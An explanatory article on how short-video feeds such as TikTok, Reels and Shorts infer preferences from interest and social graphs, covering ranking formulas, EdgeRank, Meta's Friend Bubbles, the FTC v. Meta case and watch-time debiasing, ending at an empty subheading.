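# Interest-graph and social-graph recommendation: how short-video feeds infer preferences, and how far users can control them

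## Social graphs, interest graphs and how a feed is assembled

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a person sees on opening a social media app. Far more material exists than anyone could look at, so software called a recommender system selects and orders what each user sees. The older method relies on the people and accounts a user has chosen to connect with. Short-video feeds such as TikTok's For You, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts rely mainly on how the user behaved toward earlier videos: whether they watched to the end, swiped away, liked the clip or sent it to someone. The technology industry calls the first kind of evidence the social graph and the second the interest graph.

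In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. In a social graph, the points are people or accounts, and each line is a friendship or a follow. The term became popular in May 2007, when Facebook (2007) opened its site to outside developers and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, described the social graph as "the network of real connections through which people communicate and share information". Zuckerberg was offering developers a way to distribute their applications through this network. When one person added an application, a notice could appear in a friend's News Feed.

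An interest graph links each user to the topics, styles and creators that a platform estimates they like. Users may declare some of these interests, for example by ticking "pets" or "travel" when they sign up, but short-video platforms infer most of them.

Suppose Ana and Ben install an app on the same evening. Ana adds ten friends but watches nothing, while Ben watches ten videos but adds nobody.

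Ana's feed can now show whatever those ten friends post and, if the app allows resharing, whatever they reshare. It will show a cousin's wedding photographs although Ana has never shown any interest in weddings. If the friends post nothing this week, the feed will be empty. If Ana has just taken up pottery but none of the friends care about it, the feed won't show any posts about it.

Ben's first ten videos were popular clips, because the app had no other information to use. Ben watched two pottery videos to the end and swiped away from a football clip within a second. The next batch can include pottery videos by any stranger on the platform, and less football. It would include the cousin's wedding only by luck. Ten videos are also weak evidence of Ben's interests, since Ben may have liked the music or put the phone down while a clip was playing. The difference between the two feeds matters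 a good deal for control, because Ana can remove a name from the list of ten friends that Ana made, while Ben has no such list to edit.

### Most feeds mix the two

Social graphs and interest graphs are sources of evidence about what users want to see, and most large platforms now use both. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes three ways for a post to travel. Under subscription, it reaches the people who follow its author. In a network, those people can reshare it to their own followers. In an algorithmic feed, it goes to whoever the software predicts will respond, whether or not they are connected to the author. The essay treats these as idealised models that no platform follows exactly. YouTube, for instance, combines subscriptions with a large amount of prediction. Even a feed limited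 to followed accounts usually needs some prediction to order the posts. The order matters because users may not see every post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

X, formerly Twitter, has been unusually open about how it builds such a mixture. The company released code for its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation for an update that May, X (2026) describes drawing posts from two sources, the accounts a user follows and a software search of the whole platform. A single model then ranks all the posts together. The system also looks up the list of followed accounts before it starts, along with other facts about the user. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, cautions in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X released only part of the code, so the documentation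 is better evidence of the design than of what any given user sees.

TikTok also combines the two graphs, though less evenly. It has a separate Following feed, and TikTok (2021) told users that following an account can also affect later recommendations elsewhere in the app. Connection-based platforms have borrowed more from interest-based ones than the reverse, adding strangers' videos as friends' posts take up a shrinking share of viewing time.

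### Wei's account of TikTok

*TikTok and the Sorting Hat*, by the former Hulu employee Eugene Wei (2020), is the most influential description of this change. Wei argued that building a feed from a social graph had always been "a sort of approximation, a hack". It assumes that people will like most of what the accounts they follow post, but hardly anyone shares all of another person's interests. The assumption becomes less accurate as the graph grows to include colleagues, parents and casual acquaintances. TikTok users didn't have to follow or befriend anyone, because the app assembled a relevant feed from their reactions to the videos they watched, which Wei called "passive personalization".

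*And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, a later essay by Wei, adds the business side of the argument. A follow-based feed is empty until the user follows someone, so Facebook and Twitter worked hard to get new users to a minimum number of connections, which TikTok did not need to do.

Wei also thought short videos mattered because they give the platform more evidence per minute. Ten minutes of 20-second clips produces 30 reactions, while one ten-minute video produces one, though the platform can also note where the viewer stopped. ntv's *Wie Tiktok die sozialen Medien aufmischte* (2026), a German broadcaster's retrospective, holds that the algorithm was decisive, not the short videos. If Wei is right, the two are hard to separate, because the algorithm learns faster from short videos.

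Wei's evidence is a well-placed observer's account rather than an experiment. Wei's friends at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, said that time spent in the app doubled after ByteDance's recommender replaced the one in Musical.ly, the lip-sync app that became TikTok. People with access to the data confirmed a sharp jump, but the essay gives no figures, and ByteDance was also spending heavily on advertising. Wei's description of TikTok as "more of a pure interest graph" is slightly too strong, since TikTok counts follows among its inputs. The narrower claim that a feed can become relevant without any follows is consistent with everything TikTok has published about how it treats new users.

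### An interest graph is mostly numbers

An interest graph usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a user or a video, so that a computer can calculate how well they match. Some platforms also keep topic labels, which for Ben might read "pottery: yes, football: no", and X's system looks up the topics a user follows.

In an invented example where each embedding has only two numbers, Ben's is (0.9, 0.1), the pottery clip's is (0.8, 0.2) and the football clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The system compares Ben's embedding with each clip's by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, which is called taking the dot product. Pottery scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Football scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the pottery clip is the better match.

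Real embeddings are longer. The model in *GRank* (2025), tested on data from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, uses 128 numbers, and the small model that X released uses 256. Training adjusts all of these numbers until the matches predict how people responded, so engineers do not decide what each one stands for. The result may track a taste that has no name, or something that nobody asked about. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Netflix users complained that the service matched film thumbnails to their race, and Netflix answered that it did not ask for race. Both could be true, according to the essay, because viewing history alone can be enough to reproduce the category.

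By the same essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The drawback for users is that their profile has no entry labeled "pottery" that they can delete. Pressing a button only adds one more piece of evidence, and how that changes the profile depends on the model.

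### From the pool of videos to the screen

Between the moment Ben opens the app and the moment a video plays, most large recommenders go through the same sequence.

Short-video feeds start from a pool of eligible videos. On TikTok, videos must pass moderation to enter the pool, and TikTok excludes videos from account holders under 16 from the For You feed.

Retrieval comes next and cuts the pool to a smaller set of candidates. On a typical video platform, according to *RADAR* (2025), retrieval reduces billions of videos to about a thousand, and a middle step called pre-ranking reduces those to the low hundreds. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from the ByteDance team that builds shopping recommendations (a different product from For You), reports a similar funnel and puts the time available at a few hundred milliseconds. The funnel exists because a careful prediction for every video in the catalogue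 would take far too long. Retrieval uses a quick calculation, often the dot product above, and leaves the slower model for the videos that remain. If retrieval misses a video, that video never gets ranked, even if Ben would have loved it.

For each candidate, a ranking model then estimates the probability of each type of response the user might make. X's model covers 15 types, including liking, replying, muting the author and reporting the post.

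A value formula turns these probabilities into one score per video. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P("Not interested") + …

A company sets its priorities through the weights. Suppose finishing a video counts 1, a like counts 2 and a press of "Not interested" counts −5. Video A has probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.02 for the three responses, and scores 0.60. Video B, with 0.40, 0.15 and 0.01, scores 0.65 and goes first. If the company lowers the weight of a like to 1, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.50, so A goes first, although neither Ben nor the videos have changed. X's documentation gives the form of this weighted sum but not the values of the weights.

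Platforms then adjust the ranking with rules for variety and safety. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too alike, for example because they share a soundtrack, and X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. X applies some rules before scoring, dropping posts that contain a user's muted keywords or come from blocked accounts. Muting a word therefore gives users much firmer control than signalling dislike, because the filter removes matching posts, while a predicted dislike only lowers a score that other predictions may raise again.

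Finally, the app shows the video and logs the user's response, which it uses in the next round of recommendations. Kuaishou continuously trains a model on such logs, according to *PROMISE* (2026). Some newer designs separate the selection steps less sharply. *OneTrans-V2* runs all three on one neural network, which processes the user's history once instead of three times, but it still narrows the candidates in stages.

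The logged responses include both explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is an action the user means as feedback or a choice, such as a like, a follow or pressing "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as evidence of interest although the user did not offer it as feedback, such as watch time, a replay or a skip. Using a short-video feed always produces implicit signals, because the video plays and adds watch time even when the user does nothing.

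### What TikTok says its feed uses

TikTok first explained For You in June 2020, in a post that the trade outlet Tubefilter (2020) covered. In the version dated November 2023, TikTok (2023) sorts the inputs into user interactions (likes, shares, follows, comments, the videos a user makes), information about the video (captions, sounds, hashtags) and device and account settings such as language and country. Settings get less weight because users do not choose them to express their preferences. TikTok gives one example of relative strength, in which finishing a longer video is a strong indicator of interest and being in the same country as the creator is a weak one. It says follower counts and a creator's earlier hits are not direct factors, though a large following still tends to bring more views.

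New users can pick categories of interest. Those who pick none see a general feed of popular videos, and their first likes, comments and replays begin to personalise it.

TikTok is more open about passive behaviour in a fuller explainer. It lists watching, finishing and skipping videos among the inputs, and says the system's predictions include the chance that a user will spend a certain amount of time on a video. TikTok says the system also uses other people's behaviour. If another user, even a stranger, engaged with the same two videos as Ben, the system may predict that Ben will like a third video that person engaged with.

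The two documents are good evidence of what kinds of data go into the recommendations, but they give no weights, so they show very little about how much each kind counts. The explainer's list is also explicitly non-exhaustive.

### Control, and how outsiders test it

To steer their feeds, TikTok users can use a "Not interested" option, keyword filters, and a refresh that starts the feed over. These tools give users control, as the term is used here, if users can predict what they will be shown, change it, and keep it changed. For example, someone who presses "Not interested" on diet videos has control if they can roughly predict the effect, if diet videos then become rarer, and if the videos stay rare after the person stops pressing it. A tool may meet only some of these conditions. Wei, who at times found TikTok's algorithm "too clingy", thought it was easy to retune by finding and liking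 a video from a new subculture, which would bring more like it. Removing a subject may be harder than adding one this way.

Since platforms rarely open their systems, outside researchers rely on sock-puppet accounts, which they run on a script to see how the platform reacts, and on data donation, in which real users hand over their viewing records. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used both methods. Its five scripted accounts each watched 1,000 videos under a fixed policy. One skipped everything, one watched everything to the end, and the rest mixed watching with skipping, liking or following at set probabilities. The donated records covered 9.2 million views by 347 people, who had used their right under EU data protection law to obtain their data from TikTok.

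To test a button, researchers can use scripted accounts to vary one behaviour and hold the rest constant. However, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, notes that its scripted accounts expressed disinterest more persistently than real people might, and never took up a new subject in place of the unwanted one. Donated records show how real people behave, but their behaviours all vary at once. The records are also incomplete, because about 800,000 of the 4.9 million donated videos had been deleted or made private by the time researchers looked them up.

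An audit summarised in *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used scripted accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video, and found a significant number of them illogical. However, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier scripted-account (sock-puppet) studies and found that their results reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly. It also warned that TikTok may not take likes and follows into account when someone browses through the website, which is where Vombatkere and colleagues ran their scripted accounts.

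## How connection-based feeds select posts, and why platforms added strangers' videos

A connection-based feed starts with a short list of candidate posts, which for Ana are the recent posts of her ten friends. With so few friends, the feed could show the newest post first. But many people on Facebook had hundreds of friends and more new posts than they would ever read, so Facebook scored each post and put the highest-scoring ones at the top.

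### EdgeRank

Facebook called its early scoring formula EdgeRank. An "edge" was any action on a post, such as publishing it, commenting on it or liking it. Every edge had an affinity, a weight and a time factor, as The Next Web (2011) explained, and a post's score was the sum over all its edges:

score = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who took the action. Facebook calculated it from explicit actions, according to Search Engine Watch, so someone who often commented on a cousin's posts would have a high affinity with that cousin. Weight depended on the type of action, and time decay reduced an edge's value as the edge aged.

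Facebook kept the real values secret, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that posting a photo has a weight of 1, a comment 0.6 and a status update 0.5, and that every edge loses half its value in a day. Ana's feed has three posts to order:

| Post | Edge | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | Cousin posted it yesterday | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
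| Wedding photo | School friend commented just now | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Holiday photo | School friend posted it just now | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Status update | Colleague posted it just now | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The wedding photo scores 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 and goes first. Without the school friend's comment, it would have scored 0.45 and come second, behind the holiday photo. None of the three factors depends on what a post is about, so the colleague's update would still come last if it were about pottery, Ana's new hobby.

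EdgeRank ordered the News Feed until 2011, according to The Daily Dot. A machine-learning model then replaced it. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, estimated in MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. It still used EdgeRank's factors of affinity, weight and time decay. The change made the order of posts much harder to explain, but most posts still came from people the user knew.

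### What a list of friends can and cannot do

Unfollowing lets Ana control the sources in this feed. If Ana unfollows the colleague, the effect is predictable and lasts until Ana follows the colleague again. Ana can also see why each post appears. For example, the wedding photo is there because Ana and the cousin are friends. Ben, whose feed relies on watch time, has to guess why a video appeared.

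This control applies to people, though, not subjects. If a friend posts about both pottery and politics, Ana can only follow or unfollow the friend. Posts from someone she has unfollowed can also return to her feed when a friend reshares them.

The list also serves social purposes, so it can be a poor guide to what someone wants to read. Ana might accept a manager's friend request, or keep an old classmate on her list, because doing otherwise would be awkward. Friend lists also go out of date. Judge James Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) in FTC v. Meta, an antitrust case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes longtime users' lists as an often outdated archive of people they once knew. In a 2022 email thread, Meta executives wrote that "a lot of people's friend graphs are stale". Users could prune their lists, but that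 takes effort and may offend someone.

### Friends' posts ran short

A feed of friends' posts also depends on friends posting, and people now post much less in public. According to trial figures cited by the District Court, about 1 in 20 active Facebook users publishes an original post in the News Feed on a given day. At that rate, someone with 100 active friends would get about five new posts a day, perhaps a couple of minutes' worth. On Instagram, the rate is about 1 in 30 or 40 for the main feed, although 1 in 6 or 7 people post a story, which disappears after 24 hours.

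Much of the sharing moved to private messages. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and group chats let people send a photo to a few close friends instead of 1,000 acquaintances. By 2018, Facebook users were sending 63 times as many messages a day as posts.

Instagram staff concluded in an internal presentation that Meta's own ranking was unlikely to have pushed out friends' posts. They blamed the shrinking supply, warning that "we are running out" of posts from friends and family to show. This is fairly good evidence, because they were trying to diagnose a problem in their own product. But the ranking may also have reduced the supply, since people whose photos have to compete with professional videos may see less point in posting them. Boasberg found that the other changes, including better phones, better AI and the arrival of TikTok, helped make people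 reluctant to post in public, and that this reluctance then reinforced those changes.

The shortage mattered because Meta makes its money from advertising and shows more ads to people who stay longer. A user who runs out of friends' posts may close the app. Strangers' videos remove that limit because the supply is enormous, creators often post the same clip on several platforms, and a recommender needs to find only a few good matches for each viewer. Faster, cheaper mobile data made it practical to watch videos anywhere, and better AI made the matching good enough.

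TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, showed that an app could work almost entirely without friends' posts. In 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok. Meta added Reels, its own short videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

Meta spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Reels also reduced Meta's advertising revenue in the short term, because it carried fewer ads than other parts of Meta's apps. TikTok put that loss at 6% of Meta's ad revenue for 2022. So Meta's immediate aim was to keep users from leaving, and it expected to add more ads later, as it had done with Stories.

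Two of Meta's experiments supported the decision. In the larger one, Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld it from a control group. The people with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. In the other, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on Facebook barely changed in either group.

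The District Court took these results as a sign of what users really want, although users regularly say in surveys that they would like more posts from friends. The Reels result is strong evidence about time spent. The friends' content test is weaker than it looks, because it increased friends' posts, a modest share of the feed, by a fifth and could not show how people would respond to a feed of mostly friends' posts. The extra posts may also have been less interesting ones that the ranking would otherwise have left out. Neither test shows whether people were glad they had spent their time that way.

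By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. In the previous two years the friends' share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Measuring by time exaggerates the importance of video, since a photo takes a second to look at, but the friends' share was also small by number of posts. Friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the posts people saw in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's.

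### Is friend sharing still a separate service?

These figures became central to FTC v. Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued at the end of 2020, claiming that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. To win, it had to show which products compete with Facebook and Instagram. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta answered that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

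The District Court ruled for Meta in November 2025. Judge Boasberg found that in a market including TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent, far too little for a monopoly. Without YouTube, its share was 54%, which he also found too low.

Boasberg relied most on an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, one group earned $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group received a fixed payment. The incentive group cut their use by about two-thirds, and List recorded where the time went.

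Popular apps would pick up some of this time anyway, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's phone time. An app that had taken up 10% of someone's phone time and then took 27% of the freed time would have a ratio of 2.7. A ratio above 1 suggests that people used the app as a replacement.

| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
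|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

TikTok and YouTube both did better than Snapchat, which the FTC regarded as one of Meta's few real competitors.

Bans and outages provided similar evidence. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of comparable countries without a ban, Facebook time was flat and Instagram time rose by about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure.

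The October 2021 outage of Meta's apps is better evidence about friends' posts. Reels was still new, so many people were presumably missing their friends' updates, but TikTok gained the most time during the outage, followed by YouTube. Similarly, in the Reels experiment, people who had Reels spent less time in Instagram's main feed.

The FTC did not dispute that Reels competes with TikTok, but it argued that people cannot keep up with friends and family on TikTok. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food. The supermarket then competes with pet shops, but nobody can buy the week's groceries at a pet shop. According to the memorandum, Americans still view over a billion posts focused on friends and family on Meta's platforms each day. Some of the trial evidence supports the FTC's distinction.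 TikTok has a tab for friends' videos, but users spend only about 1% of their time there.

Boasberg conceded that a friend's photo and a stranger's video differ but held that they still compete, as Sprite and Coca-Cola do. Six economists who support the FTC on appeal think this reasoning is flawed. Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, note that someone who loses electricity on a hot day may go to an air-conditioned cinema, but that does not make the cinema a competitor of the power company.

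Their other main objection concerns the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about packaging. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave. At that price even poor substitutes attract customers, so the monopolist seems to face plenty of competition. Facebook and Instagram are free, but showing users more ads is in effect a price increase. Boasberg doubted that the fallacy applied. People who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook, so he reasoned that ads could not be driving many people to TikTok. Salop and colleagues respond that if removing ads adds so little use, Meta has little reason to show fewer, as one would expect of a monopolist.

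The dispute matters less for feed design than for antitrust law. There is strong evidence that friends' posts and strangers' videos compete for the same spare time, which is enough to explain why Meta rebuilt its apps. There is much weaker evidence that a stranger's video can replace personal news, such as a cousin's wedding. People now seem to get that news more through private messages than through the feed. Boasberg called Meta's apps "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

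The FTC announced on January 20, 2026, that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Boasberg had required proof that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC argues, among other things, that the test should be whether Meta held one when the agency sued, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). The difference could matter because Boasberg allowed that friend-sharing apps may still have been a separate market in 2020. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia back the FTC in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*. On October 6, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the agency was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case.

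### Friend Bubbles put friends back into Reels

Meta has since brought the social graph back into its interest-based feed by using friends' reactions to help choose videos, which can still come from strangers. Friend Bubbles, which Meta described in a March 2026 engineering article, mark Facebook Reels that a user's friends have liked or reacted to. Tapping a bubble opens a conversation with the friend.

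The system first works out which friends matter to a user. Meta asks a random group of users whether they feel close to a particular connection in real life, along with questions such as how often the two communicate. It trains a model to predict the yes-or-no answer about closeness from evidence such as mutual friends, past interactions and location. Every week the model estimates closeness for trillions of pairs of Facebook friends. A separate model learns from what people do when they see bubbles, including whether they like, comment or reshare. Only friends who pass a fairly strict closeness threshold can appear in a bubble.

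Retrieval then looks specifically for videos that close friends have reacted to, which might otherwise never reach the ranking stage. Meta found that they also tended to rank poorly once they got there, because the ranking models had no information about how close the viewer was to the friend. Its engineers added that information to the early and late ranking models, and added a term to the value formula. In simplified form:

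new score = existing score + w × P(engagement with the video | the viewer sees a bubble)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a pottery video scores 0.60 for Ben, and a cooking video that his sister loved scores 0.55. If Ben has a 30% chance of engaging with the cooking video after seeing his sister's bubble, and w is 0.5, the new term adds 0.15, which raises the cooking video's score to 0.70 and puts it first. Meta can adjust w to make friends' reactions count for more or less.

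Friend Bubbles is a little like EdgeRank, which also raised a post when a close friend reacted to it. Meta reports that reactions such as love or laughter lead to more engagement than simple likes, much as EdgeRank gave some kinds of interaction more weight than others. However, EdgeRank used friends' actions to order a limited set of posts, whereas Friend Bubbles uses them to pick from a vast supply of videos. A bubble also shows Ben part of the reason for a recommendation, but not how much the sister's reaction raised the score.

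According to Meta, videos with bubbles get higher interest ratings in surveys, and users who see bubbles spend more time watching and interacting, mostly in longer sessions. Meta also says bubbles lead people to a wider range of topics and creators. It gives no figures for the size of these gains, and bubbles may not be the cause. Videos that several friends enjoyed may simply be better, and people who see many bubbles probably have more friends on Facebook and may use it more anyway. Showing the same videos to similar users with and without bubbles would test whether the bubbles themselves make a difference.

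People with few friends on Facebook get little from the feature, and Meta lists this as an unsolved problem. Unlike the early News Feed, Reels can still show them videos from strangers.

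## What watching, skipping and liking tell the system

A full-screen feed plays one video at a time, so every video it shows gets a response. Whether Ben watches the pottery clip to the end, leaves partway through or swipes it away at once, the app can log which video was on the screen and for how many seconds. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that such a feed has no videos that users were offered but did not open. Even a video that Ben rejects immediately has a watch time close to zero.

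A page of thumbnails gives the platform less evidence of what a viewer likes. If Ana taps one of twelve thumbnails, the tap is good evidence about that video, but she may have found the other eleven dull or never noticed them. A list of friends' posts has the same problem, since two or three posts may be on the screen at once. Kuaishou's app has both a page of thumbnails and a feed where videos start by themselves. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that a click is the critical signal on the page of thumbnails, while viewing time becomes important in the feed. The paper's dataset records 12 kinds of feedback for each video shown.

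Autoplay also has a drawback, because a clip that plays automatically is not evidence of interest. Ana chose the video she tapped, but the pottery clip played without Ben choosing it. A video's position in the feed also affects how people respond to it. Ben may swipe away the fortieth clip because it is bedtime, and *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) warns that full-screen feeds amplify this kind of position bias. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) compared engagement with new posts in three layouts on the Indian platform ShareChat. Engagement was higher in the full-screen feed than in a grid of thumbnails or a home feed that required a click, possibly because people who had opened the full-screen feed already wanted to watch videos.

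### The signals one by one

For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues collected the donated TikTok histories that Vombatkere and colleagues later reused. Dividing the number of times users took each action by the number of views gives a rough idea of how common that action is.

| Action | Times per 1,000 videos viewed |
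|---|---|
| Watched to the end | about 450 |
| Skipped in the first fifth of the video | about 240 |
| Liked a video | 122 |
| Followed an account | 9 |
| Commented | 6 |
| Shared a video | 3 |
| Searched | 1 |

The figures for likes and shares are somewhat too low because TikTok's files lacked two months of likes and all shares before late July 2021. About half the donors lived in Africa and nine in ten were 34 or younger, so other groups may behave differently.

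**Watch time** is the only signal that every view produces. The median view in these histories lasted 82% of the video. A long view may mean that Ben enjoyed the clip, but it can also come from passive viewing or inattention, according to *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers about YouTube Shorts. Any watch time also includes the time a viewer needs to recognise that a video is uninteresting.

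**Completion** can be a weak sign of interest, because a six-second clip may end before the viewer has decided whether to leave. The threshold also varies. ShareChat counts a play as successful after 98% of the video, while researchers working with Kuaishou data have used 50%. A **replay** suggests stronger interest, unless the clip loops automatically while nobody is watching.

**Skips** are common, but treating them as dislikes can make a recommendation model's predictions worse. In *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that users in a Kuaishou dataset skipped videos about as often as they watched a substantial part of them. The researchers trained a standard recommendation model with watched videos as positive examples and randomly chosen videos as negative ones. When they added skipped videos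 to the negative examples, the model's predictions got worse.

The reason seems to be that Kuaishou had already selected videos to suit each user. A skipped video was more likely than a random one to share a detailed category with a video the same person had watched. If Ben skips one pottery clip out of five, it is a mistake for a model to treat the skip as a dislike of pottery, because he may have disliked the music or seen the same technique yesterday. Pan and colleagues got better predictions from a model that allowed a video to match some of a user's interests and miss others. Chang and colleagues add that a short watch can mean the user was quickly satisfied, as when Ben gets the glaze recipe in four seconds and moves on.

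**Likes** are deliberate, but some people like almost everything they enjoy and others almost nothing. Likes can also be a social gesture. In the TikTok histories, people finished 38–42% of videos from accounts they followed and 44–46% of videos from other accounts, yet they liked the followed accounts' videos more often. Ranking the two groups by likes would therefore reverse the order given by completion. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that some of those likes were meant to support friends.

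**Comments** and **shares** take more effort, but people also comment to argue and share to mock or warn. A share may also reflect the recipient's taste more than the sender's. A **follow** is evidence of interest in a creator, though sometimes the user just knows them. Following an account also does not work much like subscribing to it. Over 120 days of use, the average number of accounts that donors followed rose from 40 to 350, but those accounts' share of the videos they watched stayed at about 10%.

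**Searches** are rare but unusually specific, because users type the subject themselves. They may still reflect a passing need, such as how to unblock a sink. **"Not interested"** is the most direct negative signal, and its main weakness as evidence is that hardly anyone presses it. Pan and colleagues found these explicit rejections far rarer than skips.

TikTok also predicts whether a user will save a video as a favourite, tap its soundtrack or interact with its creator's profile. These actions can help to distinguish between reasons for watching that watch time alone can't separate. If Ben taps the soundtrack of a pottery clip he watched twice, the music may have held his attention more than the pottery.

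### Why seconds mislead

Suppose Ben watches 9 seconds of a 10-second pottery clip and 24 seconds of a 60-second cooking clip. The typical viewer watches 6 seconds of a 10-second clip and 30 seconds of a 60-second clip.

Ben watched the cooking clip for 24 seconds and the pottery clip for 9. But he watched the pottery clip 1.5 times as long as is typical for clips of its length, and the cooking clip only 0.8 times as long, which suggests he preferred pottery. A recommender that learns from raw watch time can overrate long videos because of this error, called duration bias. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou's recommendations had shifted toward longer videos over 11 months.

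The percentage watched ranks the two clips correctly here, 90% against 40%, but it tends to favour short clips. If Ben had watched 6 seconds of the pottery clip and 33 seconds of the cooking clip, pottery would still come first, by 60% to 55%, even though he watched a typical amount of the pottery clip and an above-average amount of the cooking clip.

Kuaishou's correction, called the duration-deconfounded quantile method, or D2Q, works in three steps:

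1. It sorts past views into equally large groups by video length.
2. Within each group, it replaces the seconds watched with a rank between 0 and 1. If Ben's 9 seconds beat 80% of views of similarly short clips, the view gets 0.80. If his 24 seconds beat 40% of views of similarly long ones, that view gets 0.40. One model then learns to predict these ranks for all lengths.
3. To estimate the watch time of a new video, it predicts the rank and converts it back into seconds using the video's own length group.

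The estimate is ŵ = Φₖ⁻¹(h(u, v)), where h is the predicted rank for user u and video v, and Φₖ⁻¹ turns a rank into seconds for length group k.

The last step converts predicted ranks back into seconds, which limits what the correction does for Ben. A predicted rank of 0.80 for another short pottery clip becomes 9 seconds, and 0.40 for another long cooking clip becomes 24. If the platform ranks by expected seconds, the cooking clip still comes first. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regard longer viewing of longer videos as a natural effect that a prediction should keep. D2Q helps the model estimate Ben's taste more accurately, but the value formula determines whether that taste or the expected seconds count for more.

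In a 24-hour live test, each version of the recommender served 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people. A version of D2Q that sorted videos into 30 groups by length raised total watch time by 0.746% compared with a model that predicted seconds directly. Improvements at Kuaishou usually add around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The test shows that better predictions helped Kuaishou hold attention, but it does not establish that people got videos they liked more.

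Newer methods adjust watch time for more than the video's length. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), by Liu, Han and colleagues, compares each watch time with reference distributions for both the user and the video. A 20-second view therefore counts for more from someone who usually leaves after five seconds.

The YouTube Shorts model of Chang and colleagues also corrects likes, dislikes and other responses. One part of the model predicts a response using only the video's length, the user's habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part learns to account for the difference between that prediction and the actual response, such as why Ben stayed longer with this clip than he usually does with clips of that length. It divides this difference into how much the user watches, how actively the user responds and whether the response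 is positive or negative. The final score leaves out how actively the user responds, since an active response might be an angry one.

In a 14-day test, this model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, with no notable change in the other measures the company monitored. This is larger than Kuaishou's 0.746%, but the two figures measure different things, and Chang and colleagues do not define "enjoyment". The model also replaced a whole scoring stage, so the correction for length may account for only part of the gain. The scores provide better evidence for the correction itself, because their viewing component stayed roughly level as videos got longer, while predicted watch time rose.

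### Videos that few people have watched

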